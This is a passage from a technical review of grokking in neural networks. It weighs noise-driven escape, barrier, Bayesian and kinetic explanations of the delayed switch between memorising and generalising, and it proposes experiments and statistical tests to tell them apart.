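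Changing B at a fixed η would remove this confound, and Ersoy and Wiesner list batch size among the settings that should control the delay. An experimenter could use their 512 samples, keep η at 0.002 and raise B from 16 to 512. If drift causes the switch, the number of steps should stay the same throughout. If the switch is an escape that follows the Arrhenius law, the logarithm of the escape time should rise in proportion to B, and the network should never escape at B = 512, because every batch is then the full dataset and there is no sampling noise.

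The height of the fitted barrier is also a problem. The line's slope implies a height of about 0.15, fifty times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner give for the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the network's 170 dimensions, but in the standard formula, the extra dimensions change t₀, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

Solving their equation for the weaker pattern at λ = 0.32 gives a barrier of about 0.028. It also gives a penalised loss of 0.320 for the trapped solution and 0.340 for the solution the networks escaped to. If the equation describes these networks, they did not escape to the optimum, although the explanation requires them to. The direction is also surprising because Wang and Jacot proved that, for small λ and η, such jumps go only from higher rank to lower.

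Another run came closest to ordinary grokking. The training set had only 25 samples, and the test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs before falling sharply. But the stated batch size was 64, so unless the batches repeated samples, each step used the whole training set and there was no sampling noise to cause the escape.

Results from ordinary grokking networks give little support to escape by noise. In 297 runs, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a switching time proportional to η^(−0.5), where η is the learning rate, so a tenfold increase in η shortened the time only about threefold. Escape over a barrier would make the time depend on η more steeply than 1/η. Networks also grok with full-batch training, which has no sampling noise, as in the norm-clamp experiments.

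Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, tested added noise on two-layer networks that learned modular addition late under full-batch AdamW. When trained with plain gradient descent and random noise of equal strength in every direction, the networks did not fully generalise within a million steps. A moderate amount of noise raised test accuracy to about 60–80%. This shows that such noise is not enough for full generalisation, but the comparison changed the optimiser as well as the noise. Adding the same noise to AdamW would be a cleaner test.

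### The dispute over a barrier

Physicists call a change first-order when one distinct state replaces another as the most probable, as vapour replaces liquid when water boils. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) argues that grokking is a change of this kind.

They trained networks with weight decay and added noise until the distribution of the weights stopped changing. This distribution is a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior. In one of their models, the target combined a linear and a cubic function of the input along a hidden direction. With strong noise, the weights of every hidden unit along that direction fluctuated around zero. As the noise weakened, the weights of some units lined up with the direction while the others stayed near zero, much as droplets coexist with vapour. In ensembles of 200 networks, the cubic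 part of the target began to emerge at a noise variance of about 0.18, and the change was sharper in larger networks. The theory depends on the amount of data divided by the noise variance, so doubling the data has the same effect as halving the variance. For modular addition, their equations predict a similar transition.

These transitions happen as the experimenter changes the noise, the amount of data or the width. All the networks had reached equilibrium, so the result does not show how long a network takes to switch states. The theory also averages over all possible inputs instead of using a finite training set. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance.

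In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for the barrier directly by estimating the volume of weight space that corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They call the logarithm of this volume the entropy. Their sampling method tracks the combinations it has visited and pushes the weights towards the rarer ones. They applied it to one-layer transformers that compute x + y or x² + y modulo 67.

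Among networks with low training loss, they found no shortage with intermediate test accuracy, and networks that generalise took up most of the volume. They conclude that the network crosses no barrier and that grokking is not a first-order transition. They compare grokking to the slow relaxation of glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast to reach its most stable arrangement. On this view, the network ends up at the generalising solution because that solution has more volume, as in the Bayesian explanation, but slow movement determines when it gets there.

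The evidence against a barrier is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The entropy map adds together all networks with the same loss and accuracy, wherever they are in weight space. There may be many networks with 50% test accuracy that training can reach from a particular memorising network only by first raising the loss. The map would then look smooth even though the path had a barrier.

The two studies also measured different things. Rubin and colleagues followed the weights of single units as the noise changed, under a Gaussian prior. Zhang and colleagues counted every setting within fixed limits equally and varied the training loss. They suggest that differences in architecture and data explain the disagreement, and both studies may be right about their own networks.

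An experimenter can check for a barrier by saving a network on the plateau and continuing to train it with plain full-batch gradient descent in small steps. This never raises the penalised loss, so if the network still switches, there was no barrier on its path. A failure to switch is less informative, because the network may just need more steps.

The volume of the generalising solution is also in dispute. Acharya and Dhakal found that the loss rises very steeply around it and infer that it occupies a narrow region. But their sharpness measure depends only on the steepest direction, and a solution that is steep in one direction can still have a large volume if the loss is flat in many others. Even total curvature predicted volume poorly in Cullen and colleagues' networks.

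Zhang and colleagues also built an optimiser called WanD, which adds noise and steers the network away from training losses it has visited often. On addition modulo 67, it generalised after about 2,000 steps, about as fast as AdamW, and nearly eliminated the delay between memorising and generalising. The weight norm rose to about 175, well above the fixed norm of 30 they had used to suppress grokking under AdamW. WanD can thus find generalising solutions with a very high norm and without any penalty. Because WanD removed most of the delay, this result does not show what ends the plateau in ordinary training.

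### Transitions in the posterior and in training

Chen and colleagues define a Bayesian transition as a change in the most probable solution as the number of training examples, n, grows. In a dynamical transition, a network moves from one solution to another as training time, t, grows with n fixed. Their network for compressing six numbers shows that a Bayesian transition can happen without a dynamical one.

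When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the preferred solution changed from five corners to six between 600 and 700 training samples. They then trained networks by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 samples, where the posterior already favours six corners. They did not observe a move from five corners to six in 4,500 epochs with a batch size of 20, or 225,000 steps. They suggest that a high barrier or a large distance between solutions can prevent the move or make it very rare.

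This is consistent with their conjecture that every dynamical transition has a matching Bayesian one. Their calculations support the conjecture for most of the transitions they saw but are inconclusive for two. Even if true, the conjecture does not predict when a network will switch during training. For example, a matching Bayesian transition at 300 samples would not determine when a network training on 1,000 samples makes the same transition.

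The researchers started these networks near a four-corner solution with a high loss so that the networks would pass through several plateaus. The order of the plateaus therefore depends partly on where training began.

### Starting from the rival solution

An equilibrium posterior does not depend on the starting weights. If training samples from it, a network started from the later solution and one started from the earlier solution should eventually spend the same fraction of their time in each solution. In a kinetic process these fractions can differ, because a network that starts from the later, slower-growing solution has little residual loss to drive the growth of the earlier one.

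The most informative starting point is a solution that is slow to learn but has the lower posterior probability. The experimenter can produce it by training on data that only this solution fits, then changing to the ordinary data. The Bayesian explanation predicts that the network will eventually leave this solution, while a purely kinetic explanation predicts that it will stay. Under norm pressure, the network leaves only if it can reach a solution with a lower penalised loss.

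The starting point may eventually stop affecting the outcome, but only after the experiment has ended. Suppose a noisy network moves from solution X to solution Y with probability 0.00001 per step and back with probability 0.000001. At equilibrium the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of Y. The difference in the share of networks at Y between those that started at X and those that started at Y shrinks as exp(−0.000011t), so it takes about 91,000 steps to fall to 37% of its initial value. After 20,000 steps, 18% of the networks that started at X are at Y, compared with 98% of those that started at Y. An experimenter who stopped then would wrongly conclude that the start determines the outcome. After 500,000 steps, about 91% of each group is at Y.

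Slow mixing of this kind can make an equilibrium process look kinetic. Measuring the gap between the two groups at several times can separate the two explanations. Under the equilibrium account, the gap should keep shrinking towards zero, and the ratio of the switching rates in the two directions should equal the posterior odds. If the gap stops shrinking before reaching zero, or networks switch in only one direction, training is not sampling from a posterior that covers both solutions.

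Existing experiments show that a network's starting point can affect it long into training, but they stop too early to show whether the effect is permanent. Varma and colleagues' networks ended at different accuracies depending on whether they started from a generalising solution. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports 20 experiments in which pairs of networks trained first on different classes of data and then on the same data. Most pairs came to behave alike, but their internal representations still differed after 50,000 shared updates. The paper does not claim that the difference is permanent.

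In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the influence of a network's earlier state fades during grokking. They copied a transformer learning x² + y modulo 67 at different points in training, added tiny random changes to each copy's weights, and compared the copies as training continued. Copies made at the start soon drifted apart, stopped diverging while they memorised, and diverged again around the time they generalised. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs remained almost identical for much longer. The paper compares this to the ageing of glass. The same result would also be expected from any network whose weights had almost stopped changing, and the distance these networks moved in 20 epochs had fallen about a hundredfold by epoch 100.

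They then exchanged randomly chosen weights within each layer whenever the network's path became nearly straight, which greatly shortened the delay. Large random noise had a similar effect. This is consistent with slow mixing, but the method accepted any exchange that kept the training loss below its value at the start of training. An exchange could therefore destroy much of the memorising solution, so that the network was partly starting again rather than leaving that solution faster.

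Comparing networks from different starting points also requires a suitable measure of similarity. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113 from independent random starts. After generalising, the 16 networks trained on 40% of the pairs agreed on every test answer, so comparing their answers could not reveal any remaining differences.

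Comparing the weights is harder, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in different orders. Opus and Lu reordered the units to match, but their program moved the weights without moving the corresponding biases, which changed what the networks computed, so they reported no conclusion. Their check had missed the error because it used the same faulty program both to scramble a network and to restore it. Comparing a network's outputs before and after reordering would have caught it.

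## Testing by the law that the switching time follows

An experimenter can also vary the task diversity K and measure how quickly the switching time grows with it. All three explanations can produce a longer delay at higher K, so observing one does little to tell them apart. Two research groups have proposed equations for how much the delay grows. One equation implies that a network eventually memorises at any K, while the other implies that it never memorises above a certain K.

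### A law with no finite threshold

In Wurgaft and colleagues' model, the switch comes when the posterior odds are even, which gives

t = [ln 2 · (S_M^β − S_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

S_M and S_G are the compressed lengths of the memorising and generalising predictors, ΔL is how much memorising lowers the training loss, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Raising K lengthens the list of stored tasks, which raises S_M. The longer list also shrinks ΔL because it more closely resembles the distribution the tasks came from. The outer exponent magnifies both effects. If α is 0.5, doubling the complexity term while ΔL falls by a quarter multiplies the switching time by about seven.

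The predicted switching time is infinite only if ΔL reaches zero. An ideal memorising predictor keeps a slight advantage at any finite K, so the formula always predicts a switch. However, Wurgaft and colleagues note that the switching time can approach infinity as the two predictors become alike.

How soon that happens depends on the task. A predictor's extra loss is how much its loss exceeds that of a predictor that is given the task that generated the sequence. Over a whole sequence, the memorising predictor's extra loss is at most ln K, because it gives the true task a starting probability of 1/K. In the urn task with eight types of ball and 128 draws, the generalising predictor's extra loss is about 9. The memorising predictor's loss is therefore lower by at least 9 − ln K, which is 4.8 at K = 64 and 2.8 at K = 512. The difference becomes negligible only when K is well into the thousands.

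Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on this task. They trained networks for 100,000 steps at values of K up to 128, for two million at K = 256 and for ten million at K = 512, and recorded when the outputs were halfway between the two predictors. The switching time grew faster than linearly with K and at first followed the formula well. The last two measured times were later than predicted, because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula implies. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that their learning-rate schedule lost its effect in long runs, but a finite threshold would also delay the switch beyond the prediction at the largest K.

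The schedule also affects how a kinetic switching time scales with K. The learning rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/√t, so the sum of the learning rates up to step t grew as √t. In a kinetic equation, growth depends on that sum, so a switch that needs twice the sum takes four times as many steps. A kinetic switching time proportional to K at a constant learning rate would therefore be proportional to K² under this schedule. A switching time that grows faster than linearly in K counts against the kinetic explanation only if the experimenter keeps the learning rate constant or measures time by the summed learning rate.

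### A law with a finite threshold

Gibson and colleagues found a different law in transformers trained on K random Markov chains, with ten symbols and sequences of 256. They timed the interval from the sharp fall in loss when the generalising circuit forms to the moment when the training loss drops below that of the ideal generalising predictor. A network can beat that predictor on its training chains only by memorising something about them. The interval grew in proportion to

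(K₂ − K)^(−2),

with a threshold K₂ of about 7,000. According to this law, generalisation lasts only 32% longer at K = 1,000 than at K = 100, but nine times longer at 5,000 than at 1,000, and 16 times longer again at 6,500. Above 7,000 it lasts indefinitely.

The evidence for the exact form is thin. The fit used the median of four runs at each K and included an offset. Gibson and colleagues also counted the individual chains each network had memorised and found that, above a K of about 256, networks memorised only some of them. A straight line through the memorised fractions reaches zero near K = 5,000. Using 5,000 instead of 7,000 as the threshold changes the exponent substantially. If the interval follows the law above for K between 500 and 4,000, a law with a threshold of 5,000 would match the same end points with an exponent of about 1. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold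 is hard to detect, because the loss keeps falling slowly at large K and the network may still switch.

Even so, a threshold near 7,000 would contradict Wurgaft and colleagues' law in its original form. The generalising predictor has to estimate 90 independent probabilities from 256 symbols, which adds about 50 to its loss per sequence. The memorising predictor's extra loss is at most ln K, or 8.9 at K = 7,000. Its loss is therefore lower by at least 45 at K = 100 and by at least 41 at K = 7,000. The gap between the ideal predictors hardly changes, so the law gives no reason to expect a threshold near 7,000.

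The two laws can be reconciled if ΔL is the saving that the network can actually achieve, and limited capacity makes this saving fall linearly to zero at K₂. The Bayesian formula then gives a time proportional to (K₂ − K)^(−1/(1−α)) near the threshold, which becomes (K₂ − K)^(−2) when α = 0.5. A divergence of this kind would therefore refute only the assumption that the network can implement the ideal memorising predictor, not the rest of the Bayesian equation.

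A kinetic equation can give a different exponent. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, learning a pattern of strength q takes time proportional to 1/q and lowers the loss by ΔL = q²/2, so the time is proportional to ΔL^(−1/2). To use this difference, the experimenter has to measure the achievable ΔL at each K, for instance by training a network from a memorising start until its loss stops falling.

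### Speed at one boundary, capacity at the other

Gibson and colleagues attribute only the upper threshold to limited capacity. They explain the lower one, K₁, by a race between the generalising circuit and memorisation. The generalising circuit does not form below K₁, which they put at about 94. Of 64 training runs with different random seeds at K = 94, some formed the circuit early and the rest still had not after 50,000 steps.

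Two interventions support the idea of a race. In one, Gibson and colleagues divided the gradient on attention to the previous symbol by ten, which slowed the generalising circuit and roughly doubled K₁. In the other, they gave the network the identity of the chain that had generated each sequence, which sped up memorising and raised K₁ about tenfold.

Slowing the gradient is a cleaner test than naming the chain because it leaves the outputs unchanged for any given weights, and so alters neither the loss nor the complexity of either solution. The odds equation, with its constants held fixed, therefore predicts no shift in the boundary. Naming the chain also makes the memorising solution simpler, so the Bayesian explanation would predict a shift in the same direction as the kinetic one. Both results concern whether the network generalises in the first place, and the later switch could have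 a different cause.

To study the upper threshold, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model that contained only the memorising circuit. An encoder represents each pair of neighbouring symbols, the model averages these representations over the sequence, and a decoder turns the average into a prediction. Adding a layer to the encoder barely changed the highest K at which memorising beat the generalising predictor. Removing a layer from the decoder lowered that limit about tenfold. They conclude that the decoder can hold only a limited number of chains.

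Limited capacity is the natural explanation for this result, but a decoder that learned too slowly to memorise the chains within the 400,000-step runs would have produced it too. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train the full network to memorise 5,000 chains, then add more a few at a time, with further training after each addition. If capacity sets the threshold, the network should still lose its advantage over the generalising predictor near K = 7,000. If slow learning sets it, the network should keep memorising well above that value.

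### Where the two laws part

Over a narrow range of K, a law with a threshold can look almost exactly like one without. Consider a power law,

t = 10,000 (K/100)^1.12,

and a finite-threshold law that includes an extra factor of K, because the network has to see every task,

t = 10,000 (K/100) [6,900/(7,000 − K)]².

These are illustrations with invented constants, not fits to data. They give the following switching times in steps.

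| K | Power law | Finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 34,000 | 32,000 |
| 1,000 | 132,000 | 132,000 |
| 3,000 | 451,000 | 893,000 |
| 5,000 | 800,000 | 5,950,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,740,000 | Never |

Between K = 100 and K = 1,000, the laws differ by at most about 8%. If switching times vary by 30% between seeds, detecting that difference takes roughly 90 seeds at each of three values of K. At K = 3,000 the laws differ by a factor of two, and about three seeds at each value are enough. Extending the range of K is therefore much more efficient than repeating runs within it.

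The extra range requires longer runs. In this example, a million steps are enough at K = 3,000, because both laws predict a switch by then. At K = 5,000, the power law predicts a switch within a million steps, while the threshold law predicts one after nearly six million. At K = 10,000, the run must last well beyond 1.74 million steps, and a failure to switch would still fit a steeper power law. In general, the factor (1 − K/K₂)^(−2) reaches 4 at half the threshold and 100 at nine tenths of it, so the most useful values of K lie between those points.

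This is impractical in some tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues lengthened their urn runs fivefold when K doubled from 256 to 512. If the required length kept growing at that rate, K = 8,192 would need more than six billion steps. Lowering the threshold would take less compute than raising K. Gibson and colleagues' reduced model had a threshold of only about 100 with the shallower decoder, and a full transformer with a weaker decoder might have a threshold low enough for ordinary runs to cover both sides of it.

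A comparison also needs a single definition of the switching time. Gibson and colleagues count a network as having switched once it does slightly better than the generalising predictor, while Wurgaft and colleagues require it to be halfway to memorising. A network that can memorise only a tenth of its chains would meet the looser definition but might never meet the stricter one. This difference alone could create a threshold in one set of results but not the other.

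### The disputed task-diversity threshold

Researchers have disagreed about whether in-context regression has a finite threshold. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on K regression tasks and varied the amount of training at each K. In an eight-layer network, more training brought the outputs closer to the memorising predictor when K was at most about 16,000, and closer to ridge regression when K was about 33,000 or more. The threshold was the same whether they added data through larger batches or more steps.

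Raventós and colleagues looked at the time course of training in a four-layer network, whose threshold was near K = 2,900. Up to K = 1,024, the step at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew as K^0.47. At higher K, the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended at two million steps, later than the power law predicts. They took this departure from the power law as a sign that networks above the threshold learn in a fundamentally different way.

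Wurgaft and colleagues object that absolute distance from ridge regression is the wrong measure. For example, a network's distance from ridge regression could fall from 0.04 to 0.03 while its distance from the memorising predictor falls from 0.10 to 0.07. The network would be closer to ridge regression, but the difference between the two distances would have shrunk from 0.06 to 0.04. Their own regression runs at large K showed this pattern.

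The objection is correct but incomplete, because a shrinking lead does not have to reach zero. Some of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks levelled off before fully memorising, and a network at large K could level off before the halfway point. Only a run that crosses the halfway point can show that there is no threshold at that K.

The learning-rate schedule may explain the break in the power law, a possibility that neither group discusses. Raventós and colleagues raised the learning rate steadily during the first half of each run and lowered it during the second. During the rise, the summed learning rate grows as t², so a time proportional to K^0.47 corresponds to a sum proportional to K^0.94, which is nearly linear in K. Suppose the network with K = 1,024 came closest to ridge regression halfway through its run. If the sum required kept growing as K^0.94, a network trained on more than about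 2,100 tasks would finish training before reaching its closest point. The curve would then break near the reported threshold even if nothing about the learning had changed. Repeating the runs at a constant learning rate would test this.

The result for batch size is harder to explain away. If the evidence depended on the number of fresh samples, larger batches over the same number of steps should have let the networks memorise longer lists of tasks, raising the threshold. The threshold stayed within the same factor of two. The test is only moderately sensitive, because with a switching time proportional to K², doubling the threshold would take four times as much data.

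The threshold also depends on the network. Raventós and colleagues raised it by adding layers or widening the embeddings, and lowered it with stronger weight decay. On nearly the same task, the two-layer networks of Carroll and colleagues stopped memorising somewhere between K = 128 and K = 362, about a hundredth of the threshold for eight layers. Training lengths also differed between the studies, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of capacity and speed.

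### How fitted constants absorb a rival mechanism

A law that leaves out a mechanism can still fit well if its constants absorb that mechanism's effects. In Wurgaft and colleagues' equation, γ includes the effects of the initial loss, the batch size and the sequence length, and α describes how the loss falls during training, so both constants depend on the speed of learning. Refitting γ can therefore hide a kinetic effect of the learning rate, just as it can hide an effect of batch size. For example, if doubling the learning rate halves the switching time, multiplying γ by 2^(1−α) reproduces the new time exactly.

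The complexity exponent β allows a similar substitution. Wurgaft and colleagues fit it separately for each network width and find that it falls exponentially as the feed-forward layers widen. They suggest that larger networks penalise complexity less. But larger networks may simply memorise faster, and the two accounts predict similar switching times. With α = 0.5, a generalising predictor of 2,000 bits and a memorising predictor of 10,000 bits, lowering β from 0.50 to 0.45 divides the switching time by 2.9. If the memorising predictor takes 100,000 bits, the same change divides it by 3.4. A network that memorised three times faster at every K would match both figures to within about 15%.

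Gibson and colleagues' law is also open to after-the-fact fitting, because its threshold, exponent, scale and offset all come from the switching times that it describes, and no theory yet predicts the exponent of 2.

The remedy is to measure the constants separately, as Nguyen and Reddy did when they measured the memorisation exponent on one part of their network before predicting how the whole network would behave. An experimenter could also fit the relation between β and width on narrow networks, use it to calculate β for a wider one, and predict that network's switching times without further adjustment. If that prediction failed but a refitted β matched the switching times, the match would be very weak evidence.

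### Scoring both laws on the same runs

The two laws come from different tasks, networks and definitions, so their separate successes do not show which is better. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, offer a useful template for comparing them directly, although they did not study switching times. They trained networks on addition with 13 prime moduli and ten training fractions, using 50 seeds for each combination. They then measured how much a property of the internal representation varied between seeds, and compared two curves for the peak of this variation, one that grows without limit as the modulus increases and one that levels off.

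Both curves had two adjustable constants, so neither could fit better merely by being more flexible. Bi and colleagues compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. The curve that grows without limit scored 11.4 points better, and 16.8 points better in another set of runs that reached larger moduli. Bi and colleagues also stated which results would have counted against their claim of a sharp transition, such as a peak that levelled off.

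Their comparison included only one rival curve, as they acknowledge, and scored both curves on the points used to fit them. This is a serious limitation because laws of switching time differ mainly outside the range where they are easy to fit. A fair test would fit both laws to the same runs at values of K up to about half the suspected threshold, then score them on larger values. Holding out scattered points from the middle of the grid would mostly test how well the laws interpolate. The experimenter should also hold out at least one whole batch size and one whole network width, so that no constant is fitted to them.

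Each law should predict a distribution of switching times, not just an average, so that it can be scored by the probability it assigns to the held-out results. Runs that end without switching also count toward the score, through the probability the law assigns to a switch after the run's end.

### A proposed combined experiment

The predictions of this proposed design come from the equations, not from data. The design uses the Markov-chain task with fresh sequences at every step and a constant learning rate. The transformer has no LayerNorm, so its total norm affects its outputs. Its decoder is small enough that the expected threshold is a few hundred chains.

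The experimenter would cross three changes, which gives eight conditions:

- The weight norm is either free, with ordinary weight decay, or clamped at its value when the generalising circuit has just formed.
- The batch size is either B or 4B, with the same learning rate.
- The network starts either from random weights or from a generalising solution, obtained by training on an endless supply of new chains before the K fixed chains begin.

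In every condition, timing starts when a network training on the fixed chains first matches the generalising predictor. Networks that start from a generalising solution should begin with the same norm that ordinary networks have at that moment.

| Change | Norm-pressure explanation | Bayesian explanation | Kinetic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp the norm | No switch, if a falling norm causes it | Little change, if the preference comes from volume | Little change, if the outputs keep the same size |
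| Use a batch of 4B | No change | One quarter of the steps | No change |
| Start from the generalising solution | No change | Little change | Later, because memorising has no head start |
| Make all three changes | No switch | One quarter of the steps | Later, by the same factor as for the new start alone |

The head start could be large. In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, a network memorises up to a few hundred times more slowly once it can copy from the context, so a short period of memorising before then replaces a much longer one afterwards. The Bayesian column assumes that evidence comes from counting fresh samples and that γ keeps the value fitted in the ordinary condition. If the larger batch delays the switch instead, the switch probably depends on noise carrying the network over a barrier, a mechanism that none of the three columns includes.

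The norm-pressure column applies only if the memorising solution has the lower norm, which the experimenter should check at each K before starting. Otherwise, clamping the norm could make the switch happen earlier. Applying the changes in combination also helps to identify mixed causes. If the clamp delays the switch without preventing it, and adding the generalising start delays it further, then both the norm and the speed of memorising affect the timing.

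If results vary by 30% between seeds, 20 seeds per condition give about an 80% chance of detecting a 30% difference between two conditions. Each seed should have its own set of chains and its own starting weights. Testing eight conditions at each of three values of K (0.25, 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected threshold) takes 480 runs. At a million steps per run, the total is about twice the number of steps in the 13-modulus experiment by Bi and colleagues.

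Some runs will end without switching. Statisticians call these results censored, because the experimenter knows only that the switching time exceeds the length of the run. Leaving them out makes the estimated switching time too short. Suppose 12 of 20 runs switch after an average of 600,000 steps and the other eight reach a million steps without switching. If the chance of a switch is the same at every step, the best estimate of the average switching time is the total number of steps that all 20 runs took before switching or ending, divided by the number of switches. That is 15.2 million divided by 12, or about 1.27 million steps.

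The pattern across runs can refute a law that predicts a late switch, although a single censored run cannot. Suppose all 12 switches came within the first 200,000 steps. If every run had the same constant chance of switching at each step, a chance high enough to produce those switches would leave only about 1% of runs unswitched after a million steps, yet 40% remain. The runs would then seem to form two groups, as Gibson and colleagues' networks did near the lower threshold, and the experimenter should estimate the share that never switch separately from how long the others take.
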